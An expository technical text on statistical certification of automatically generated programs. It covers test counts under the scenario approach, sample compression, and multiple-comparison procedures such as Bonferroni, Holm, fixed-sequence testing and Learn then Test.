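When a compiler keeps a program's structure fixed and tunes only its numerical settings, the scenario approach of Marco Campi and Simone Garatti can require far fewer tests. The compiler draws n random inputs, called scenarios, treats each one as a constraint on the settings, and picks the best settings that satisfy all the constraints. The number of tests needed then depends on the number of settings, d, instead of K.

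Suppose a compiler has only one setting to choose, a program's time limit, and sets it to the longest of n observed running times. More than 1% of future runs can exceed this limit only if all n observed times fell below the 99th percentile, which has probability 0.99^n for continuously distributed times. Keeping that probability below 5% takes 299 observations, the same number as for an artifact fixed in advance, even though the compiler chose from infinitely many limits after seeing the data.

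For d settings, the probability that the chosen artifact has a violation rate above ε is at most

Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. This binomial tail is also the probability that a fixed artifact with violation rate ε would have fewer than d violations in n tests. Tuning d settings thus costs as many tests as allowing a fixed artifact d − 1 violations. The running example requires 473 tests for two settings, 913 for five and 1,568 for ten. Tuning ten continuous settings thus takes fewer tests than choosing among a million fixed candidates.

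The formula requires one of two strict conditions, which Berger (2025) sets out in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*. The first requires each constraint to allow a convex set of settings, so that any mixture of two allowed settings is also allowed, and requires the settings that satisfy all possible constraints to form a region with some interior. The second, called nondegeneracy, essentially requires that only one smallest group of scenarios determines the result. It excludes distributions in which some inputs have a positive probability of recurring exactly, and nobody can check it when the distribution is unknown. A search over program structure usually fails the convexity condition, because a mixture of two working programs is generally not a program.

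Berger proves a bound that requires neither convexity nor nondegeneracy. It applies if at most d of the scenarios are always enough to reproduce the result, the order of the scenarios does not matter, and adding a scenario that the result already satisfies does not change the result. With d = 5, the running example needs 1,259 tests, compared with 913 from the binomial tail and 3,946 from an older bound that also requires neither condition.

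### What the search learns from failed tests

A search usually tries only a tiny fraction of the programs in its language, so counting all of them can require more tests than necessary. A smaller count can be enough if the search gets little information from the tests.

Suppose the search receives only a pass or fail for each candidate, where a pass means passing all the tests, and it stops at the first pass. Every result before it stops is then a fail, so the next candidate doesn't depend on which tests the earlier ones failed. The search therefore follows a single sequence of candidates that is fixed before the tests, and K in the table is the maximum number of candidates in that sequence.

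The proposer may use randomness, as a language model does when it samples programs. Fixing the random choices fixes the path, so the bound holds for each sequence of choices and also on average. The random choices must be independent of the test inputs. A proposer whose prompt or training data included the tests does not meet this condition.

A search that continues after a pass, perhaps to look for a faster program, can branch after each candidate, taking one path on a pass and another on a failure. Twenty rounds can therefore lead to as many as 2^20 − 1 different candidates, or about a million. The running example then requires 1,678 tests instead of the 597 for 20 candidates on one path.

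AUTO's search uses counterexamples, which create far more paths. *Selecting Representative Examples for Program Synthesis* (Pu, Miranda and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard loop. Each new program has to fit only the counterexamples found so far, and the loop ends when a check of the full data finds no more. The final program therefore depends on the data only through the counterexamples.

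Sample compression, an idea due to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, uses this limited dependence. Suppose that the search gives up without a certificate if it has not succeeded after k counterexamples. The argument has three steps:

1. Choose any k positions in the list of n tests, in a particular order. Feeding the inputs at those positions to the proposer as counterexamples produces some artifact.
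2. This artifact does not depend on the other n − k tests. If it is bad, it passes all of them with probability below (1 − ε)^(n−k).
3. There are at most n^k ordered choices, including those with fewer than k counterexamples. The search's actual result comes from one of them, so the familywise risk is at most n^k (1 − ε)^(n−k).

With n = 2,000 and k = 5, n^k is 3.2 × 10^16. At δ = 5%, a clean final record supports an upper bound of about 2.0% on the violation rate, compared with 0.15% for an artifact fixed in advance. If the order of the counterexamples does not affect the result, dividing n^k by the number of possible orders lowers the bound only from 2.0% to 1.8%.

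Other forms of feedback can have a similar effect. If the search receives the number of tests out of n that each failed candidate passed, each failure has n possible scores, so k failures can again lead to about n^k candidates.

Some counterexample searches have a better bound. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues study "stable" compression schemes, in which removing an example outside the compressed set leaves that set unchanged. An ordinary loop has this property if the checker always returns the first failing test in a fixed list and gives the proposer no other information, because removing a test that never served as a counterexample would not change the run.

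This helps because the tests can be divided into 2k equal blocks. The counterexamples lie in at most k of them, and a search using only those blocks would have produced the same artifact, so the other half of the tests had no influence on it. There are fewer than 4^k ways to choose k blocks, so 4^k replaces n^k, though only about half of the tests count. For n = 2,000 and k = 5, the upper bound falls from 2.0% to 1.0%.

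The table compares how many tests the running example needs under three kinds of feedback. A search that succeeds after k failures has tried k + 1 candidates.

| Failures before success, k | Pass or fail only | Counterexamples, general bound | Counterexamples, stable search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | 985 | 879 |
| 2 | 408 | 1,791 | 1,158 |
| 5 | 477 | 4,487 | 1,996 |
| 10 | 537 | 9,412 | 3,392 |

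The comparison for equal k overstates the disadvantage of using counterexamples, because a counterexample can save the search many wasted proposals. With 1,996 tests, a search with pass-or-fail feedback could try about 26 million candidates, while a stable search could use five counterexamples. Which is better depends on how quickly each would find a working program.

These figures require a limit on k set before the search starts. Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, consider bounds that instead use the number of determining examples found in the data. If the order of the data does not matter and a condition similar to stability holds, no valid bound based on that number alone can be lower than k/n at any confidence above 50%. With five determining examples among 2,000, the bound must be at least 0.25%.

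## Which error should be controlled, and what counts as one search

The test counts derived so far keep the familywise risk within the error budget. An operator could limit a different error instead. Some of the alternatives need far fewer tests, but they require knowing more about the candidates or about how someone picks among them.

### Five possible targets

Call a candidate bad if its violation rate exceeds ε. Let R be the number of candidates that pass the tests, and V the number of bad candidates among them. Let â be the artifact that ships, and let S be 1 if an artifact ships and 0 if none does. The last column of the table uses the earlier search, in which 10 of 1,000 candidates are perfect and the other 990 have violation rates just above 1%. The bad candidates make independent mistakes, each candidate takes 299 tests, and the operator ships one of the passing candidates at random.

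| Target | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Familywise risk | P(V ≥ 1) | over 99.9% |
| False discovery rate | E[V / max(R, 1)] | 83% |
| Error of the shipped artifact | P(S = 1 and p(â) > ε) | 83% |
| Average loss | E[S · p(â)] / E[S] | 0.83% |
| Bayesian posterior | P(p(â) > ε, given the test results) | 83% |

The false discovery rate is the expected share of issued certificates that are false. It cannot exceed the familywise risk, because the share is at most 1 and is zero when no bad candidate passes. If the operator picks at random among the passing candidates, it equals the probability that the shipped artifact is bad, but the two can differ under other selection rules. For example, if the perfect programs are slow because they perform a check that the others skip, an operator who ships the fastest passing program will almost always ship a bad one.

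The average loss is the expected violation rate of whatever program ships. In the example, most shipped programs exceed the 1% tolerance, but the perfect programs bring the average below it. This target suits an operator who loses the same amount with each failure in use, but it doesn't support claims about an individual program. The 83% posterior applies to an operator who knew the mix of candidates beforehand.

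Calibrating the test for each candidate separately does not limit the first two errors. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* about a test of whether a language model has memorised a passage. The model they tested correctly completed the last ten tokens (words or word fragments) of 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages outside it. About 24% of the apparent cases of memorisation were therefore false.

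### Only one artifact ships

Familywise control seems wasteful if the operator ships only one program. If 50 bad candidates pass but the operator ships a good one and deletes the rest, the 50 errors harm nobody, yet the search still counts as a failure under familywise control. On this view, the operator should limit only the error for the shipped program.

Wan and colleagues prove a theorem that answers this objection for their setting of an untrusted proposer and a verifier. A guarantee at level δ that holds for every possible proposer exists exactly when the whole accepted set is free of bad items with probability at least 1 − δ. Let B be the event that the accepted set contains at least one bad item, and suppose that only accepted items can ship. The proof, in the terms used here, has three steps:

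1. A bad item can ship only if it is in the accepted set. So whatever the proposer does, the probability of shipping a bad item is at most P(B).
2. Now consider one particular proposer. When B occurs, it proposes a bad item from the accepted set. Otherwise it proposes a fixed default item. The default is either in the accepted set, which then contains only good items, or outside it, in which case nothing ships.
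3. This proposer ships a bad item exactly when B occurs. The worst case over all proposers is therefore equal to P(B).

For a compiler with a fixed list of candidates, P(B) is the familywise risk.

The proposer in step 2 uses information that no real compiler has, namely which accepted items are bad. Ordinary searches can reach the same risk without it. If every candidate is bad, an operator who ships whenever something passes will ship a bad program with probability equal to the familywise risk. An operator who prefers faster programs runs almost the same risk if the bad programs are faster.

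The same equivalence appeared earlier in work on regression, where analysts often look at the data before deciding which explanatory variables to include. In *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018) prove that confidence regions are valid for the chosen model under every selection rule exactly when they are valid for all possible models at once. They note that the proof uses only set theory and nothing specific to regression. *Inference post region selection* (2025) adds that this requirement cannot be relaxed without some assumption about the selection procedure, even though it may look too conservative.

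The accepted set includes every item the verifier would accept, even if nobody has proposed it yet. If a proposer can see the 299 tests and submit any program, the accepted set contains lookup tables that pass them all, and P(B) is 1. The operator therefore has to restrict the possible programs or hide the tests from the proposer. The proposer must also be unable to loosen the acceptance rule, as it could in Wan and colleagues' example of a rule that waives certification when the proposer reports high confidence. Using the proposer's suggestions only to shrink the accepted set is harmless.

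When these conditions hold, an operator can replace the language model that writes the programs without repeating the safety argument. The equivalence covers only whether bad programs ship, not the harm they cause, since a program above the tolerance may never fail in use.

### When the selection rule is known

The probability of shipping a bad artifact is the sum, over all bad candidates a, of

P(a passes) × P(a ships, given that it passes).

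The union bound replaces the second factor with 1. If the operator picks the fastest candidate before testing and tests only that one, the second factor is zero for every other candidate, so 299 tests are enough.

Picking at random among the passing candidates also helps if most of them are good. With 900 perfect candidates and 100 just above the tolerance, random picking ships a bad program only about 0.5% of the time, although the familywise risk is 99.4%. But if all 1,000 candidates are bad, it ships a bad one almost every time. An operator who picks at random therefore needs evidence about the pool as well as knowledge of the rule.

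Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, study a fixed rule that accepts a model's answer if its uncertainty score is below a threshold. An earlier method chose the largest threshold that kept errors in a calibration sample within a limit. They construct a case in which this method exceeds its target error rate, because raising the threshold can make the accepted answers either better or worse on average. Their corrected method limits the error rate averaged over calibration samples and future questions, but they state that it gives no guarantee for the particular threshold in use.

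Familywise control has a similar limitation. Kuchibhotla and colleagues note that a guarantee over all searches does not carry over to the searches that ended with a particular choice. For example, a procedure that issues a certificate in only 5% of searches could satisfy a 5% familywise guarantee even if every certificate it issued were false.

### The dispute over multiple-comparison corrections

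Medical researchers have long argued about the same problem. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests, as the formula for K candidates replaces δ with δ/K. Rothman (1990) opposed it in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, which *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) describes as the clearest statement of the objection.

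Rothman argues that the chance of wrongly rejecting a particular true hypothesis is 5% whether researchers examine one hypothesis or a billion. In his view, a correction presumes that chance explains everything in the data, and it makes researchers miss real effects. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, adds that the meaning of a result should not depend on how many other tests someone performed. He recommends that researchers simply describe which tests they ran and why.

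Rothman's first point corresponds to the per-artifact guarantee, which remains true in a search of any size. That guarantee is enough for readers who see every result and consider each one separately, but a compiler that ships whatever passes needs a guarantee that covers the whole search.

The second point misdescribes the correction. Frane replies that the Bonferroni method controls the error rate even if only some of the hypotheses are true, so it supports statements about each hypothesis. The same holds for the union bound, which adds up the risks of the bad candidates no matter how many good ones there are. The union bound also limits the expected number of false certificates, which is a stricter standard than familywise risk.

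Controlling familywise error leads to more missed discoveries. An artifact with a violation rate of 0.1% passes 299 tests about 74% of the time, but it passes the 757 tests needed for 100 candidates only 47% of the time. However, a compiler can often generate more tests easily, while an epidemiologist usually cannot recruit two and a half times as many patients.

Perneger's complaint also applies to compilers. A program with 299 clean tests can be certified if it was the only candidate, but not if it was one of 100. *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* repeats the complaint but notes that corrections make more sense for their original purpose, accepting or rejecting batches of goods. Certifying a program is a similar decision, although the error to avoid in the batch example is rejecting a good batch.

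Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, accept that the problem exists but prefer a different solution, a multilevel model that treats the effects under study as draws from a common distribution and pulls noisy estimates towards that distribution's mean. They simulated eight schools whose true effects differed little. Ordinary comparisons between schools found at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The multilevel model found at least one in 5% of them, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. *Generics in science communication* (2026) cites this argument as a reason for making no further adjustment.

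A Bayesian operator also does not need to know K. Suppose that 1% of a generator's programs are perfect and the rest have error rates just above the tolerance. A program that passes 751 tests without a failure then has a 5% chance of being bad, whether the search tried a hundred programs or a million. If only 0.1% are perfect, reaching 5% takes 981 tests. The operator therefore has to know the share of perfect programs to choose the number of tests.

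Estimating that share from the test results can be difficult. Two generators might both produce programs with an average violation rate of 5%. If the first generator's rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, about 17% of its programs meet the 1% tolerance, and a program with 299 clean tests has a 4.1% probability of being bad. If the second's follow a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95, the rates cluster around 5%, only 0.3% of its programs meet the tolerance, and a program with 299 clean tests has a 63% probability of being bad.

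Gelman and colleagues also assume that nothing known beforehand distinguishes the items being compared, or that the model includes whatever does, so a search that improves its programs round by round does not fit the simple version of their model. They also argue that effects in social science are almost never exactly zero, so false positives in the usual sense hardly exist. This argument does not apply to compilers, because violation rates above 1% are common, unlike effects of exactly zero. They concede that a correction "may not be such a bad idea" for a study that had about 20 ways to compare the sex ratios of attractive people's children, where true differences are tiny.

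*Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) defends corrections that cover every possible selection rule. Analysts often cannot state their rule in advance because they try several methods, look at plots and change their minds. Choosing the model with the most significant coefficient, which is a realistic habit, requires the full correction. An automated compiler can follow a written rule more strictly, but its operator may still change prompts or restart the search after a disappointing result.

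The positions rest on different assumptions:

| Position | Candidates before the tests | Main error to avoid | Who picks the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothman, Perneger | Many effects are real | Missing a real effect | Nobody; readers see every result |
| Gelman and colleagues | They come from a distribution that a model can describe | Getting the sign or size of an effect wrong | Anyone, if the model is right |
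| Berk and colleagues, Wan and colleagues | No assumption | A false claim about the selected item | Anyone, for any reason |

The last row applies to a compiler operator who knows little about the generator and ships a program because it passed. If the operator had reliable data on the generator's past output, the Bayesian calculation would be a serious alternative.

### What belongs to one search

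Familywise control requires deciding which candidates belong to the family. The family needs limits. Shaffer, in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, calls it impractical to control errors over all potential comparisons in a large social survey. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) recommends adjusting in confirmatory studies when several tests lead to one final conclusion and decision.

For a compiler, a usable criterion is to count a test as part of the search if its outcome could have changed what the operator certified. An abandoned run counts if the operator would have certified a program that passed in it. Restarts with a new random seed count for the same reason, and so do earlier versions that failed and led to the current one.

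Candidates do not count if the operator drops them for being too slow, without looking at their test results. Berk and colleagues make the same exception for variables that an analyst removes without using the outcome data. A candidate that must meet several requirements still counts as one candidate, by the intersection–union argument.

Candidates from different teams that use the same tests belong to one family if the organisation would ship whichever program passed. If each team ships its own program regardless of the others' results, each team's claim that its program is good has a separate family. The organisation's claim that none of its programs is bad needs a family that includes them all, so the same results can be enough to support each team's claim but not the organisation's.

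Two cases are harder. In the first, an operator plans to try up to 100 programs and stop at the first one that passes, and the first program passes all 299 tests. K is still 100, even though only one program was tested, because if it had failed, the operator would have tried a second and might have certified that one instead. The criterion therefore has to apply to the plan, not only to the tests that were run. The same is true in regression, where an analyst with ten explanatory variables has 1,023 models to choose from, even if the analyst fits only one.

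In the second case, one team tries 200 programs on a public test set and publishes the inputs on which they failed. Another team reads the results and writes a single program, which passes the same tests. The earlier tests count as part of the second team's search, even though it never ran the 200 programs, because different failures could have led it to write a different program. The right K is the number of different programs the second team might have written across all possible results, which nobody can list. Drawing a fresh test set after the program is final would reduce K to one.

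### When a library needs a different target

Some compilers produce thousands of small artifacts for separate tasks, and the operator deploys every artifact that passes. Familywise control limits the chance that the resulting library contains even one bad artifact. If the operator can tolerate a few bad artifacts and repair them individually, the false discovery rate is usually the better error rate to control.

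The standard method for controlling it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Gao and colleagues show that it amounts to repeated pruning: test every item at a strictness that depends on how many remain, drop those that fail, and repeat until nothing changes. If only clean records can earn a certificate, the procedure certifies all R passing artifacts when

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δR/K.

The number of tests therefore depends on K/R instead of K. This version is valid if the candidates' results are independent, but sharing test inputs usually makes them dependent. A stricter version divides δ by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K and is valid under any dependence. The table gives the number of tests for 5,000 candidates in the running example.

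| Candidates that pass | Independent results | Any dependence | Familywise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 321 | 540 | 1,146 |
| 500 | 528 | 747 | 1,146 |
| 1 | 1,146 | 1,366 | 1,146 |

This method's saving is large when most candidates pass, but it disappears when a search finds only one working program.

A false discovery rate of 5% allows an average of up to 200 bad artifacts in a library of 4,000. A user who later selects only the fastest artifacts may get a much larger share of bad ones, because the limit applies to the library as a whole. Combining artifacts also raises the risk. If 5% of the library is bad, a workflow that uses ten artifacts picked at random has about a 40% chance of including at least one bad artifact.

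## Dividing the risk over a known list of artifacts

An operator with a fixed list of artifacts still has to decide how much risk to assign to each. The operator divides the error budget δ among certificates and the tolerance ε among artifacts that will run together. These two budgets are easy to confuse.

An artifact with a smaller share of δ needs stronger evidence that it meets the same standard, whereas a smaller share of ε makes the standard itself stricter. In the running example, halving an artifact's share of δ adds only about 69 tests, but halving its share of ε doubles the number of tests.

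### Four procedures on one list

Suppose five artifacts, A to E, run on the same 1,000 random inputs, and the operator is willing to certify an artifact with a few violations. The p-value of a record with k violations is the probability that an artifact with a violation rate of exactly 1% would have k or fewer violations. For a record with no violations, this is (1 − ε)^n, as before.

| Artifact | Violations in 1,000 tests | p-value |
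|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.00004 |
| B | 2 | 0.0027 |
| C | 3 | 0.01007 |
| D | 4 | 0.0287 |
| E | 12 | 0.79 |

All four procedures rely on the fact that, for any level a, a bad artifact's p-value is at most a with probability at most a.

The Bonferroni correction certifies every artifact whose p-value is at most δ/K, which is 0.01 here. A and B pass, and C narrowly fails. The proof is the same union-bound argument as for clean records. Each bad artifact gets a p-value of at most δ/K with probability at most δ/K, and there are at most K bad artifacts, so the familywise risk is at most δ. This holds regardless of how the results depend on each other.

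The Šidák correction uses a product instead of a sum. If the results are independent and the operator tests each artifact at level a, the probability that no bad artifact passes is at least (1 − a)^K. Setting this bound equal to 1 − δ gives a = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K). For five artifacts, a is 0.01021, so C now passes as well.

This correction is valid for independent results and for some kinds of positive dependence, but not in general. If at most one of five bad artifacts could pass at a time, the familywise risk could reach five times 0.01021, or 5.1%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives a sufficient condition called association, which requires that any two quantities that never decrease when more errors occur have nonnegative covariance.

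Positive correlation between every pair of errors does not guarantee that the risk of at least one error is no higher than under independence. Li constructs three errors, each with a probability of 50% and a pairwise correlation of 0.08, where at least one occurs 96% of the time, compared with 87.5% under independence. An operator can rarely verify association and would gain little by doing so. With clean records, five artifacts need 457 tests each instead of the 459 that Bonferroni requires, and in the running example the saving never exceeds three tests per artifact, however many artifacts there are.

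Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with δ/K, δ/(K − 1) and so on up to δ, stopping at the first failure. On the list above, it takes four steps:

1. A's 0.00004 is below 0.05/5 = 0.01, so A passes.
2. B's 0.0027 is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so B passes.
3. C's 0.01007 is below 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so C passes.
4. D's 0.0287 is above 0.05/2 = 0.025, so the procedure stops.

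To see why the thresholds can rise, suppose m artifacts are bad. Before its first false certificate, the procedure has certified only good artifacts, so at least m artifacts remain and the threshold is at most δ/m. A false certificate can therefore occur only if at least one of the m bad artifacts has a p-value of at most δ/m, which happens with probability at most δ. Like Bonferroni's, this argument holds however the p-values depend on one another.

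Holm certifies everything that Bonferroni does, and sometimes more. But it certifies nothing extra if only clean records qualify and every artifact takes the same number of tests, n. All the artifacts that pass then have the same p-value, (1 − ε)^n. If this is at most δ/K, Bonferroni already certifies them all, and if it is higher, Holm stops at its first step and certifies none.

Holm can certify more artifacts than Bonferroni when the artifacts' test records differ. Suppose the operator plans 368 tests for one artifact and 299 for another, and both finish without a violation. Bonferroni certifies only the first, while Holm certifies both. But Holm's first step is the same as Bonferroni's test, so Holm certifies nothing when Bonferroni certifies nothing. For a compiler that needs only one working program, Holm therefore provides at most a wider choice of certified programs.

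A wider choice can still be valuable. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use Holm to select faster settings for running language models. For each setting, they count the prompts that the default setting answers correctly and the faster one does not. They test every setting on the same prompts, so the p-values depend on each other in unknown ways, which Holm allows. At several risk levels, they found a faster setting with Holm than with Bonferroni.

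Fixed-sequence testing does not divide δ at all. The operator chooses an order before seeing any results, tests each artifact in turn at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. In the order A to E, the first four artifacts have p-values below 0.05, so they all pass, and E fails. *Controlling Familywise Error When Rejecting at Most One Null Hypothesis* (2017) credits the method to Maurer and colleagues (1995) and to Hsu and Berger (1999). The proof is again short:

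1. Let b be the first bad artifact in the order. If there is none, no certificate can be false.
2. The procedure reaches the artifacts after b only if it has certified b. Any run that issues a false certificate has therefore issued one to b.
3. The artifact b gets a p-value of at most δ with probability at most δ, so this also limits the familywise risk.

Fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, so it tests a second bad artifact only if it has already falsely certified the first. The usual search loop instead continues after a failure and stops at the first pass, which gives every bad artifact a chance to pass.

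The disadvantage is that the result depends on the order of testing. If E comes first, the procedure stops immediately and certifies nothing, even though A has a clean record. Testing candidates in the order the search proposes them is often a poor choice, because early proposals tend to be worse than later ones.

Fixed-sequence testing can also stop early by chance when every artifact on the list is good. If five artifacts with violation rates of 0.1% take 299 tests each and their results are independent, the fifth is certified only 22% of the time, because all five have to pass. When certification requires zero violations in testing, fixed-sequence testing can improve on Bonferroni for five artifacts only with 299 to 458 tests per artifact. From 459 tests, Bonferroni certifies every artifact that had no violations, while fixed-sequence testing certifies only those before the first failure.

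### Unequal shares of the error budget

Bonferroni does not require equal shares. The operator can give artifact j a share π_j of the error budget and certify it if its p-value is at most δπ_j. The union bound then limits the familywise risk to the sum of these levels, which is at most δ if the shares sum to at most 1. An artifact with a clean record needs

n_j ≥ ln(1/(δπ_j)) / (−ln(1 − ε)) tests.

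With equal shares, each of five artifacts needs 459 tests. If the operator gives one favourite 60% of the budget and the others 10% each, the favourite needs 349 tests and the others need 528. If the best artifact turns out not to be the favourite, it therefore needs only 69 more tests than it would with equal shares.

The operator has to fix the shares before testing. In the list above, the p-values of A, B, C and D sum to about 0.041. An operator who chose the shares afterwards could give each of these artifacts a share equal to its p-value and certify all four with budget left over. In the extreme case, the operator could always give the whole budget to the artifact with the best record, which would amount to no correction.

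An operator can even assign shares to every program in an infinite language. Suppose that no program is the beginning of another, for example because each one ends with a special marker. A program of L bits can then receive the share 2^(−L). These shares sum to at most 1, because a random sequence of coin flips begins with a given L-bit program with probability 2^(−L), and it can begin with at most one program. The number of clean tests needed is

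n ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

This is the Occam bound, derived earlier for a single length by counting 2^B programs. For a 40-bit program in the running example, 40 ln 2 is 27.73 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Dividing their sum by 0.01005 gives 3,056.8, so the program needs 3,057 tests. As before, the search can use the test results in any way, but the operator no longer has to choose a maximum length.

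If some programs are the beginnings of others, the shares 2^(−L) can sum to more than 1. One remedy is to divide each share by L(L + 1), which keeps the total at or below 1. The 40-bit program then needs 3,794 tests.

Forty bits encode only five characters of ordinary text, at eight bits each. A program of 1,000 characters would need about 552,000 tests. Other weights can require far fewer tests for programs that people or language models typically write. One option is the probability that a language model generates each program from a fixed prompt. These probabilities sum to at most 1, so they are valid shares if neither the model nor the prompt depends on the tests. A program of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, would need 6,959 tests. The operator has to use the probability under the original prompt, even if the search later revises the prompt in response to failures.

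### Passing unused budget on

Bonferroni does not reuse an artifact's share of the budget after the artifact passes. A graphical procedure transfers that share to other artifacts. Frank Bretz and colleagues introduced the general method in 2009. Before testing, the operator draws arrows between artifacts and sets the fraction of budget each arrow will carry. When an artifact passes, the procedure moves its budget along its outgoing arrows and redirects its incoming arrows to the artifacts it pointed to. The procedure stops when no remaining artifact meets its current level.

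Holm's procedure and fixed-sequence testing are both special cases. In Holm's procedure, every artifact starts with δ/K, and when one passes, its budget goes in equal shares to those that remain. In fixed-sequence testing, the first artifact starts with the whole budget, and if it passes, all of that budget goes to the next.

The fallback procedure, which *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) credits to Wiens, combines features of both. The artifacts have a fixed order, but each starts with some budget of its own. With 1% each and the order A to E, the procedure runs as follows:

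1. A passes at 1% and gives its budget to B.
2. B passes at 2% and gives its budget to C.
3. C passes at 3% and gives its budget to D.
4. D passes at 4% and gives its budget to E.
5. E fails at 5%.

In the reverse order, E, D and C each fail at 1%, but B still has its own 1% and passes, and A then passes at 2%. Early failures therefore prevent some artifacts from being certified, but not all.

| Procedure | Artifacts certified |
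|---|---|
| Bonferroni | A, B |
| Šidák, if its condition holds | A, B, C |
| Holm | A, B, C |
| Fixed sequence, A to E | A, B, C, D |
| Fixed sequence, E to A | None |
| Fallback, A to E | A, B, C, D |
| Fallback, E to A | A, B |

The union bound also explains why these procedures are valid. If every good artifact had passed and its budget had been redistributed, the bad artifacts would have fixed budgets that sum to at most δ. Until the first false certificate, only good artifacts have passed, so no bad artifact can have more than its budget in that case.

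The table does not justify trying every procedure and reporting whichever gives the longest list. For drug trials that measure several outcomes, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes Bonferroni, Holm and graphical methods and advises choosing one before the trial. The arrows, starting budgets and order should also be chosen in advance.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, turn these procedures into a general recipe for choosing the settings of a trained model. It has four steps:

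1. List the possible settings. For each one, the hypothesis to reject is that its risk exceeds the tolerance.
2. Calculate a p-value for each setting from data that played no part in training the model.
3. Apply any procedure that controls the familywise risk. The settings it certifies form a set, which may be empty.
4. Choose any setting from the set.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the set meets the tolerance, so we can reuse the same data to make the final choice. The risk can be a rate of pass-or-fail violations or the average of any other loss between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a program's output that is wrong, as long as the p-value is valid for that loss.

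One of their examples is a model that labels the objects in photographs. It scores each possible label and outputs those above a threshold, with 1,001 possible thresholds to choose from. The goal is to keep the average share of wrong labels below 20%. Raising the threshold usually removes wrong labels, so the natural order for a fixed sequence is from high thresholds to low. Neighbouring thresholds give almost the same results, so Bonferroni wastes much of its error budget by treating them as separate chances of error.

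If the operator does not know where the good settings are, the sequence can start from several points. Each starting point gets an equal share of δ, and testing continues from there until a setting fails. With 20 starting points among 1,001 settings, a setting with a clean record in the running example would need 597 tests instead of 986.

*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure for a system that searches documents. A small language model first reads an extract, then reads the whole document if its confidence is too low. If its confidence is still too low, a larger model decides. Two thresholds control when the small model's answer is accepted. For a fixed first threshold, raising the second can only reduce disagreement with the larger model, but changing the first can increase or reduce it. *CascadeFilter* therefore makes a separate sequence for each value of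 the first threshold, divides δ among the sequences and tests each from strict to lenient. It then chooses the cheapest certified pair of thresholds, or uses the larger model for every document if no pair passes.

Learn then Test also handles several requirements for each setting. The setting's p-value is the largest of the p-values for its requirements, so the setting passes only if it passes the test for every requirement. By the intersection–union argument, δ does not need to be divided among the requirements.

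In *RubricWorld*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the risk in a similar situation. Their system edits a language model's grading instructions and accepts an edit only if it corrects enough errors and introduces few new ones at several points on the grading scale. They split each edit's error budget equally among the confidence bounds for these requirements. This is stricter than necessary for deciding whether to accept the edit, but it makes all the reported bounds valid at the same time. The guarantee covers one edit, and Pu and colleagues note that a guarantee over all rounds would need a further division.

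### Finding a good order

A natural order may not exist when a model has several settings. Lee and colleagues found that the strictest acceptance thresholds were slower than the default and still caused some new errors, so they used fixed-sequence testing only as a secondary method. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest using part of the data to find an order and the rest to test the settings in that order.

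Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, develop this idea for choosing among settings that trade accuracy against cost. They reduce the computation of a text classifier in three ways: dropping parts of the input, stopping at an earlier layer and removing some of the model's attention heads. Combining 18, 20 and 18 values of these settings gives 6,480 configurations. Bonferroni would need 1,172 clean tests for a list of this size in the running example. Pareto testing instead proceeds as follows:

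1. Use the first part of the data to estimate the accuracy and cost of the configurations.
2. Keep only those on the Pareto frontier, where no other configuration is better in every respect.
3. Order them by their p-values on the first part of the data, from smallest to largest.
4. Run fixed-sequence tests on the second part, each at the full level δ.
5. Choose the cheapest configuration that passed.

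If we ordered all configurations by p-value alone, we would also test many that are less efficient than another configuration and no more accurate. These aren't worth deploying, but testing would stop if one of them failed. Removing them beforehand makes testing less likely to stop before it reaches the efficient configurations.

A compiler could use the same method for programs that differ in speed and reliability, starting with a slow, reliable program and testing faster ones until one fails its test. If the estimated order is wrong, the compiler may lose useful certificates, but the familywise risk does not increase as long as the second part of the data did not influence the order.

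### Dividing the tolerance when artifacts share traffic

Dividing ε is a different problem, because it concerns how often the artifacts fail in use. Suppose a system sends each request to exactly one of several artifacts. Artifact j handles a share w_j of the traffic and has tolerance ε_j. The overall violation rate is at most the sum of w_j ε_j, so the operator can choose any tolerances for which this sum is at most ε.

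The cheapest choice minimises the total number of tests. For small tolerances, artifact j needs about c/ε_j clean tests, where c is the logarithm of one over its error level. If c is the same for all artifacts, the operator has to minimise

Σ c/ε_j, subject to Σ w_j ε_j = ε.

At the minimum, moving a little of the total tolerance from one artifact to another cannot save tests. Relaxing ε_j by a small amount saves tests in proportion to 1/ε_j² and uses up tolerance in proportion to w_j. The ratio between the two has to be equal for all artifacts, so ε_j is proportional to 1/√w_j. Scaling the tolerances to meet the total gives

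ε_j = ε / (√w_j · Σ √w_i).

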